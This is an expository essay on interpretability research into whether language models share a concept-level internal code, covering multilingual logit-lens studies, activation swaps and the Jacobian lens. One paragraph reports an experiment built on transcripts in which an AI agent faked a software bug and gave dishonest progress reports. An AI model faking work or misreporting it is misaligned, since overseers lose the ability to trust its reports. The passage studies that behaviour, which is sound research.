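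Networks may also have learned something between association and formal logic. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task psychologists use with people. Given labelled objects, the model has to work out what a made-up word means, such as "blue or small, but not both". Previously, programs that build rules from logical symbols such as "and", "or" and "not" had matched human answers best. The language models matched them at least as well, but seemed to infer different rules than those programs did, so they probably weren't just implementing the same symbols. Loo and colleagues suggest that a network's version of "not" might work like the logical one for some contents and fail for others. Its reasoning would then depend on structure without following the formal rules that Fodor described.

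## Multilingual models: English, or concepts shared across languages

Translation is another way to look for reusable symbols. When a language model translates the French word *fleur* into the Chinese word 花, its middle layers might convert the French word to the English "flower" first. They might instead have separate codes for the French and Chinese words, with a link for each pair of languages, or a single code for flowers that belongs to no language. Codes of this last kind would form a vocabulary shared across languages, which is one thing people mean when they say a network has a language of its own.

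### The logit lens and its bias

A language model's output layer has a vector u for every token. It scores each token by the dot product of this vector with the final activation h, and turns the scores into probabilities:

score(t) = uₜ·h

p(t) = e^score(t) / (sum of e^score over all tokens)

The logit lens applies these two steps to activations from earlier layers. A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and Zhou and colleagues used it on addition. The method is possible because the residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer. It assumes that earlier activations are also in the format that the output layer takes as input. The Jacobian lens replaces this assumption with an averaged correction.

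The lens shows only the part of an activation that lines up with the output vectors for words. It misses anything at right angles to all of those vectors, even if later layers use it. The lens can also make a language-neutral activation look English. Suppose an activation extends 10 units along a language-neutral direction for flowers. If the output vector for "flower" contains 1 unit of this direction and the one for 花 contains 0.8, the scores are 10 and 8, and the lens gives "flower" 88% of the probability split between the two words. A model trained mostly on English may well have such a difference in its output vectors, because it was trained far more on turning concepts into English words.

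### A detour near English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to the three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One kind of prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. In others, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. For Chinese, the researchers chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that they could read each version's probability directly.

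With 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the model went through three phases when translating into Chinese:

| Layers | What the lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Nearly equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens |
| 41–70 | Mostly the English word |
| 71–80 | Mostly the Chinese word |

The same pattern appeared in the smaller models and in the gap-filling task. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English equivalent.

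Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers work in a space of concepts, rather than translating into English and then into Chinese. They think this space lies closer to English words than to words in other languages because of the training data. Their evidence is a second measurement, which shows how closely the activations line up with the output vectors as a group, on a scale where a typical output vector scores 100%. The activations scored only about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the Chinese word took over. So during the "English" phase, most of the activation doesn't line up with words in any language.

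### Are the decisions made in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that English plays a stronger role. They had four newer models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English equivalents of *du* and *le*. In general, English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

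The share of Mandarin words that went through English was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on the most languages of the four. The lens's bias affects all of these figures.

Their second experiment doesn't use the lens. They steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector v to the activation:

h → h + γ·v

Here v is a difference between activations, such as those for "love" and "hate", and γ sets the steering strength. Steering counted as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence that contained the target word. Vectors from English text generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues reason that if the space were universal, vectors from all languages should work equally well.

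This doesn't follow if some vectors are noisier than others. A model that has read much more English may represent English words more precisely, so an English vector could be the best estimate of a language-neutral direction. We could test this by averaging the French, German, Dutch and Mandarin vectors. If English vectors do better only because they are less noisy, the average should match them or come close. If the models make their choices in English, the average should still do worse.

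Another of their results fits a language-neutral code better. They mixed the activations for "the capital of Canada" in two languages in various proportions, and accuracy stayed between its levels for the two languages. We would expect this if the activation is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, because mixing would then change only the language part. However, the mixtures tended to produce answers in English.

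### Three probes, three answers

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, September 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the measurement. The study applied three probes to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One was the logit lens. Another was the *tuned lens*, which first passes the activation through a correction trained separately for each layer to predict the final activation. The third represents each language's activations as a cloud of points and finds which cloud a new activation most resembles, without using output words.

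On questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens showed much more English in the later layers than the other two methods did. In Llama 3.1, for example, it still showed a strong English component in layers where the cloud method already indicated mainly the language of the question. When the researchers followed two models through training, the cloud method and a lens-based method rarely agreed on the main language at any stage.

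None of the three probes is neutral. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, so it can hide an English stage on the way to a Chinese word, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The cloud method may recognize the script or tokens of the input, regardless of how the model represents meaning. All three also divide probability among a list of languages, so "no language" can only appear as probability spread across the list. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which probe, if any, is right.

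How much English the logit lens shows also depends on the model. In translation between non-English languages, it shows less in Aya 23 than in Llama 2, and less still in Apertus. Aya 23 and Apertus were both trained on a wider mix of languages than Llama 2. The finding that Llama 2 passes close to English is therefore a poor guide to newer models.

Some models openly use English as a pivot. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that agents with access to a translation tool translate tasks into English and plan in English. Removing the tool made their behaviour less consistent across languages, in proportion to how much they had relied on it. Two models were told to reason in the language of the task and ignored the instruction over 99% of the time. But this is evidence about what the agents write, and a model could write its plans in English while its middle layers use a language-neutral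 code.

### Swapping the word and swapping the language

Beyond using probes, we can change an activation and see which word the model outputs. If concept and language are separate parts of the activation, we should be able to change either one alone.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took pairs of translation prompts in Llama 2 7B and copied activations from the first prompt into the second. In one pair, the first task was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Without any copying, the right answer to the second prompt is the Chinese word for "lemon".

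| Where they copied | Layer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| Last token of the prompt | 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| Last token of the prompt | 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |
| Last token of the word to translate, from this layer on | 0–15 | "Book" in Chinese |

The second row changes only the language, and the last row changes only the concept. The order of the layers suggests that, at the last token, the model determines the output language before it receives the concept. After about layer 15, changing the word being translated has little effect because information about it has already passed to the last token.

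These swaps would also work in a model with separate codes for each language. It could carry "German *Buch*" into the second prompt and then use a German-to-Chinese link. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same concept over prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs. If each activation is a concept part c plus a language part, the average is

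c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅)/5

The concept remains intact after averaging. If the model had a separate code for each language, the average would blend five unrelated vectors, and no link between a particular pair of languages should be able to use it.

Averaging activations across languages worked better than using the activation from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so the gain came from combining languages. One possible reason is that averaging reduces ambiguity. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", but German *Anwalt* means only "lawyer", so averaging the two would strengthen the meaning they share. The result held in several other models, including Aya 23 8B and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 7B could also write definitions of the averaged concepts.

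This is good evidence against separate codes for each language, at least for the simple, mostly picturable words in the experiment. But a shared code could still be built from English words. If the model turned all five inputs into the English word "book", their average would still be "book", and the experiment would come out the same way.

Distinctions that English doesn't make could help show whether a model translates through English or through concepts shared across languages. German has *wissen* for knowing a fact and *kennen* for knowing a person, French has *savoir* and *connaître*, and English has "know" for both. A model that translates single words from German to French through the English word should often mix up the two French verbs, while a model that uses shared concepts could keep them apart. Dumas and colleagues didn't study words without a simple English equivalent, which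 they acknowledge as a limitation.

### Models without a dominant English

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model gives inputs with the same meaning similar representations in its middle layers, whatever their language or format. They borrow the idea from neuroscience, where some researchers think that one region of the brain integrates meanings from sight, hearing and language.

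In a comparison of 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, all four models had more similar activations for translations than for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. The logit lens, which finds the tokens nearest to a model's intermediate activations, gave different results for different models. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, those tokens were English when the input was Chinese. In Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, they were Chinese when the input was English. In BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, they were mostly meaningless symbols and showed no clear intermediate language.

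BLOOM is the most informative of the four because its middle layers represent translations similarly, even though the lens finds no pivot language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also describes shared representations in middle layers and language-specific ones in later layers. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, this pattern appears even after training on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese. This finding shows that models can develop a shared space without English, but not that sharing is a fundamental property of the architecture, as the survey claims.

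Similarity to English activations is weak evidence that a model's internal code is English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models approach the answer through similar stages in every language, and that activations for languages with plenty of training data are closer to those for English. The paper interprets this as convergence towards an English-centred path. But the similarity could also arise if the model represents these languages and English accurately in the same language-neutral code.

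Wu and colleagues also tested whether models use the shared space by steering Llama 3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts towards positive or negative sentiment. Steering with the difference between the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as steering with the corresponding difference in the language of the text. Schut and colleagues found an advantage for English, but they required a particular word to appear, which is harder to achieve than a general sentiment.

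The effect also extends to arithmetic notation. When Llama models were about to complete "4=1+" with 3, the researchers added a vector for "two" minus "three", taken from sums written out in English. At the best strength, over 90% of such edits made the model write the smaller number and then add 1 to correct the total, as in "4=1+2+1". The later layers therefore treated the inserted word as a number in the sum, rather than just repeating it.

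### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Their attribution graphs contain three main parts: the operation (find the opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. The first two are largely the same in all three languages. Separate features detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and help select the word for "large" in that language.

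They tested each part by replacing it:

- Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made Claude give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer and kept its meaning.

The replacement features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese. Dumas and colleagues found the same kind of independence between language and concept, and here the operation is a third independent part. The synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal strength before the model produced synonyms instead of antonyms, and this threshold was roughly the same in each language. The model also gets from "small" to "large" partly through changes in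 attention, which the graphs don't explain.

The languages only partly share these features. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The features for "say large" also often have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages, while French and Chinese answers depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation, which is close to Wendler and colleagues' view.

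To see how general this is, they compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are shared, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, most noticeably for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This suggests that larger models share more features across languages, although comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

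### A common vocabulary, and perhaps a grammar

Anthropic has described results like these as signs of a "universal language of thought". "Universal" is a strong word for partial overlap among three languages, with English as the default. If "language of thought" is meant in Fodor's sense, it is an even stronger claim, because it also implies rules for combining concepts.

The experiments on opposites give limited evidence of such rules. The same operation works on "small" and on "hot", so Claude doesn't need a separate "opposite of small" symbol for each language. But the operation takes only one input, and none of the prompts test a distinction like that between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", where the same words have different roles.

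Wu and colleagues came closer to testing roles. They compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation that lists the seller, the recipient and the thing sold. They swapped the two names in the notation, which kept the words the same but made the roles wrong. In most of the models, the sentence's activation was closer to that of the correct notation than to that of the swapped one, so the space shared by English and the notation contains some information about who did what. BLOOM did little better than chance, even though it gave translations similar activations, so a model can apparently share a vocabulary across languages without much sign of shared roles.

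Even in the other models, the evidence supports a common vocabulary for simple concepts, but similarity doesn't show a common grammar, meaning one set of rules that combines the parts in every language. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS suggest a test. Researchers could learn from English sentences how a model's activation changes when a noun moves from object to subject, then make the same change while the model processes German. German can put the object first, as in *Den Hund jagt die Katze* ("the cat chases the dog"), so the test could distinguish grammatical role from word order. If the model has one grammar for both languages, the English edit should make it process the sentence as if the dog were chasing the cat, even though the dog already comes first.

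## The Jacobian lens: internal states read as unspoken words

The logit lens assumes that all layers share one format. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace this assumption with a measurement. They claim that a small part of each activation in a language model is in a form that the model could output as words, and that the model reasons with this part even when it outputs none of those words. If they are right, these models have internal symbols that people can read, because each one corresponds to a word or a piece of a word. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some also used the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

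### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose we slightly change the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. Later layers pass the change on, so the final residual stream shifts a little at position t and at every position t′ after it. For small changes, the shift is roughly proportional to the change, and a matrix called the *Jacobian* gives the proportions:

shift in h_final(t′) ≈ [∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t)] · change in h_ℓ(t)

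The entry in row i and column j is the shift in the ith final number for each unit of change in the jth earlier number. This matrix differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t) over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, the *Jacobian lens* multiplies it by J_ℓ, normalizes the result and then, like the logit lens, turns it into token probabilities with the output matrix W_U:

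lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ))

The top tokens are those that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output next or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what that prompt does with a concept. Here is an invented example, in which activations have two numbers and the vocabulary consists of "spider" and "eight". Raising the first number by 1 has these effects on the scores:

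| Prompt | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about a spider's legs | +1 | +2 |
| Each of three other texts | +1 | 0 |
| Average of the four | +1 | +0.5 |

Raising the second number by 1 always adds 1 to the score for "eight" and nothing to the score for "spider".

For the activation (2, 0), the Jacobian for the question about legs gives "spider" a score of 2 and "eight" a score of 4, so we would read the activation as "eight". The averaged matrix gives scores of 2 and 1, and "spider" gets 73% of the probability (leaving out the normalization). The activation disposes the model to say "spider" in all four texts, but its link to "eight" depends on the question. Averaging over 1,000 varied prompts would weaken that link further. The lens can also miss an internal state that makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, because these effects can cancel in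 the average.

Gurnee and colleagues compared their lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found these steps best in every set, and it beat the other two even when averaged over only ten prompts. Through most of the network, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. This doesn't count against it here, because the tuned lens, which predicts the next token best, often shows the final answer at layers where the model is still computing an intermediate step.

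### A space built from a few words at a time

Each row of W_U·J_ℓ is a direction for one token. In the example, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0) and for "eight" is (0.5, 1). A real vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the token directions typically span the whole stream. When they do, we can write any activation as a weighted sum of token directions in many different ways, so saying that an activation is made of words would mean little.

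The researchers therefore limit the number of words. They define the *J-space* as all activations of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k·v_k, with no c below zero

where v₁ to v_k are any k token directions. They usually set k to 25 or less.

The J-space isn't a linear subspace, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points. With k = 1 in the example, the J-space consists of two rays from the origin, one through (1, 0) and one through (0.5, 1). The sum of these points, (1.5, 1), lies between the rays, outside the J-space. With k = 2, the J-space is the whole wedge between them. The choice of k affects how much counts as J-space, and the researchers concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, though it has some basis in measurement. When they rebuilt activations from increasing numbers of token directions, they found that beyond about 25, adding another typically helped no more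 than adding a random direction. Individual experiments used k = 10, 16 or 25.

The token directions are like a sparse dictionary with already labeled entries, but they leave out most of the activation, never explaining more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. Excluding sparse autoencoder entries that mainly trigger the next word, only about 15% of the entries lined up with a few token directions, even at the best layer. Many of the others tracked details such as the first digit of a page range or the loop variable in a piece of code.

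The researchers number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's real depth. Before about layer 38, the lens shows mostly noise, and after about layer 92 it shows the next token. The early noise could be a failure of the lens, which has the most layers to bridge there. But an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens suggests something does change around layer 38. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation varied gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other.

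The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in their invited commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suspect that 25 active directions represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. Tests with word lists support this. When Sonnet read unrelated words, the lens showed about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. When all 80 words on a list came from one category, such as animals, the lens showed nearly all of them once Sonnet had read the first few, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model seems to represent the category, which the lens breaks up into its members, much as a sparse autoencoder breaks up a curve.

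### Changing an answer through an unspoken word

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along each of two token directions, then swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "soccer" and none of "rugby" ends up with none of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby".

Researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the model's activations, it answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" while it read the message. The model didn't say "lightning" until it reported the thought. It reported the planted concept in most trials.

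These results are only mildly surprising, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. It is more surprising that the same directions also carry steps the model never mentions. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers tried 50 such two-step questions, replacing the middle step with a random alternative from the same category. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fits the new step in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

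Swapping out "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the swap didn't change the answer directly, as it would if the direction for "spider" contained some "8". In that case, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Unspoken words can also be part of a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", as the model began the next line, the lens showed "fight", and the line ended in "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so changing the planned last word also changed the word before it.

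To compare the J-space with the rest of the activation, the researchers built a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that involve it. They then split this direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part had about 6–7% of the variance in the naming experiment and 10–15% in a set of 90 two-step questions, but it had most of the effect:

| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers | Two-step answer follows the swap |
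|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

### Holding a concept while copying a sentence

Instructions can change what is in the J-space. When Sonnet copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" partway through "crookedly". When it had to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". Without any instruction, such concepts almost never appeared.

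However, in both kinds of task, mentioning the concept or sum in the prompt worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, so much of the effect may be priming. Calling the concept irrelevant reduced its presence well below the level produced by a mention alone, which is better evidence of control.

Another experiment suggests that the word for a property and the model's usual representation of that property can occur separately. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe that detects Python code without using the J-space hardly moved. In this test and three similar ones, on tense, part of speech and capital letters, genuine examples of the property moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a past-tense sentence strongly moved the probe for tense,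 while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

### One concept, several operations

If these words are symbols in an internal language, different operations should be able to use the same one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing the unspoken word "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

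The argument is good for countries, but the full results are more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues tried 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may represent many concepts in some other form.

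The failure with numbers would make sense if Claude places numbers on a helix, as other language models do. If later layers read a number's position on several circles, moving the activation along a single direction for "three" needn't give them a usable number. Yet numbers that the model computes along the way do behave like symbols. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Each of these swaps made the new result Sonnet's top prediction:

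| Swap | New result |
|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. The number 63 leads to different answers depending on which result it replaces, so the model must distinguish the stages of the calculation. It may do so by the layer at which a number appears, without any symbol for the number's role.

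An internal word in one language can also affect an answer in another. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet answered 大 ("big"), and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). As with the logit lens, this doesn't settle whether the model works in English, because the directions for "big" and 大 may share a language-neutral part.

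The researchers also applied the lens to individual components. The input side of one transcoder feature matched words for water in several languages together with common French words, and its output side promoted the French word *eau*. This looks like a simple rule for combining a concept with a language. More generally, MLPs in the middle layers amplified token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, as we would expect if many operations read them.

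### What works without the J-space

Many tasks don't depend on these unspoken words. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in various languages and swapped the unspoken name of the language, for example replacing "Spanish" with "French". The model then said French when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text.

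The researchers ran a similar test on the number of characters in a line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents on a curve. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text with the same line width, hardly any numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed F to S. The model probably uses a curve for line breaks and a word for answering questions, so the same quantity can have both a basis description and a symbolic one.

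To suppress the J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active token directions at each position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say. Even with the widest range of layers, Sonnet did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. On analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets, it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps can replace unspoken words.

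Anthropic says the model can still recall simple facts without its J-space. This seems right when the model chooses an answer from a list, but on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, it also fell well below Haiku's level. Some of those questions may require several steps, but the boundary between recall and reasoning is less clear than Anthropic's summary implies. About 25 directions are typically active and only ten were removed, so the tasks the model could still do may use some of the others.

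### Whether the method builds in its result

The lens ranks the tokens in a vocabulary, so it can only find words. If a model also reasoned with images or spatial layouts, the lens would miss them or translate them badly. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their account may be incomplete, but suggest that words could be special because a language model can act only by producing tokens. In some layers, the MLPs amplified the dictionary entries most closely aligned with the J-space even more than they amplified the token directions, so the words may only approximate the model's own symbols.

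The comparison between the J-space part and the remainder isn't neutral either, because the lens selects directions with a large average effect on the output, so we would expect the remainder to have less effect. A stricter control would use directions that change the final activation just as much but don't favour any particular word. If swaps along those directions redirected the model's answers equally well, the results would be explained by the size of the directions' effect on the output rather than by their link to words.

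Still, the model said "6" in the spider example, which the method doesn't guarantee. The direction was chosen because it makes the model say "ant", so it could simply have done that.

The researchers also tested whether teaching a model what to say when interrupted would change its behaviour without an interruption, as it should if the model reasons with words it is disposed to say. They trained Haiku 4.5 only on replies to requests to pause and reflect on its principles. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, and asked for a progress report. The training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked the model to reflect. Suppressing 176 token directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, suppression undid only part of the improvement.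 This is fairly good evidence that the words affect behaviour, at least for the kind of honesty in the first test.

Concepts that take several tokens are a more practical problem. "Blackmail" appears in the lens only as "black". The researchers' *template lens* handles these concepts by averaging activations from passages that end just before a chosen word. When they used its directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model gave German as the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the directions for the names' first tokens didn't work. But the template lens needs a list of words in advance, and it sometimes shows the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

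### Words without syntax

Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The lens could give the same list for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS suggest that language models do represent roles such as chaser and chased. In Claude, these roles might lie outside the J-space, or in an arrangement of token directions that a ranked list doesn't show.

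A word's effect can also depend on the layer. The researchers wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked Sonnet either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" at the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But across 63 such items, removing the implied word's direction at these layers made the model about five times as likely to give the implied answer when it was supposed to avoid it. At later layers, the removal made the model less likely to give that answer in either task. The same word therefore seems to serve as information in the earlier layers and as an intention to say it in the later ones. This dependence on depth is unlike a language, where we would expect a symbol's use to depend on its role in a sentence.

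Dehaene and Naccache see hints of something closer to a language. In the middle layers, a few tokens score far above the rest, as expected if a continuous system imitates discrete symbols. They relate this to their view that people think in a "quasi-symbolic language of thought" with grammars, and recommend studying the parallel further. But a set of independent word detectors could produce equally uneven scores, so the scores are at most evidence of discrete symbols. The experiment with blended countries also suggests discreteness, since the activation settles on one country. However, the part outside the J-space settles too, slightly later, so discreteness doesn't seem limited to the words.

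Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the early studies of modular addition and Othello's linear board, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses. Anthropic has also released code and a demonstration for open models, which should help researchers find out whether small models have a J-space, a question the paper leaves open.

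## Translating activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of single words but doesn't show how the words are related. A sentence can state those relations, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in English. If the descriptions were accurate, we could translate a network's internal states into English, though this alone wouldn't show that the states have a grammar.

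### Translation by shared belief

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) was an early attempt to translate the messages that networks send each other. The researchers studied pairs of networks, or agents, that learned to play cooperative games. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The agents exchange vectors at every step, and training rewards them only for playing well, so nobody decides what the vectors mean. The researchers called this code *neuralese*.

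Machine translation usually learns from texts that exist in both languages, but there are none in neuralese and English. Andreas and colleagues therefore recorded people playing the same games, and matched each vector to the human phrase that would give a listener the same beliefs. A listener who receives a message z can work out how likely each state x of the speaker is:

p(x | z) = p(z | x)·p(x) / (sum of p(z | x′)·p(x′) over all states x′)

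The mismatch between a vector z and a phrase z′ is then

D = Σₓ p(x | z)·ln[p(x | z) / p(x | z′)]

which is zero when both lead to the same beliefs. The full version also takes into account what the listener can see, and averages over the situations in which the messages occur.

In an invented example, a car is at the intersection half the time, and the agent sends a certain vector only then. People at the intersection say "going" 70% of the time and "at the crossing" 30% of the time, while people elsewhere always say "going".

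| Phrase | Belief that the car is at the intersection | D |
|---|---|---|
| "Going" | 41% | 0.89 |
| "At the crossing" | 100% | 0 |

If we translated the vector into the phrase people use most often in the same state, we would choose "going", which is nearly useless to the listener. Choosing the phrase that gives the listener the same beliefs as the vector does would produce "at the crossing" instead.

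We could instead choose the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, but that phrase may be false. Suppose a language can only describe a shape as having "few" or "many" sides, and the listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. If triangles and hexagons are large and pentagons are small, calling a hexagon "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues preferred to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents. They also proved that in simple games, if the mismatch in beliefs is at most D, this choice lowers the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most √(2D).

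The translations worked better for naming colours and describing birds than for driving. In the driving game, a simulated human listener chose which of two states the speaker had been in. The listener was right 57% of the time with translated vectors, 50% with random translations and 77% with messages from people. The agents were right 85% of the time with each other's vectors, so the English phrases conveyed little of what the vectors contained.

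Activations inside a network are harder to translate than messages. A message has to contain whatever its listener needs to know. Later layers of the same network use an activation along with information from other token positions, so no single activation has to be complete. We also can't record what people say in the same situation as a middle layer. Andreas and colleagues suggest treating any network with an encoder and a decoder as a speaker and a listener. This would show what the decoder could infer about the input, but not necessarily how it uses that information.

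### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe the activations of another model, the target. Pan and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 as LatentQA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that they had a separate language model write prompts designed to give the target's activations a known property, along with questions and answers about the prompts. They then ran the target on the prompts and trained the verbalizer to answer each question correctly from the activations.

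Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone it should take.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations.

Each question contains placeholder tokens, one for every activation the researchers want to ask about. After the verbalizer's second layer, they add the target's activation v to the verbalizer's own activation h at the placeholder:

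h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

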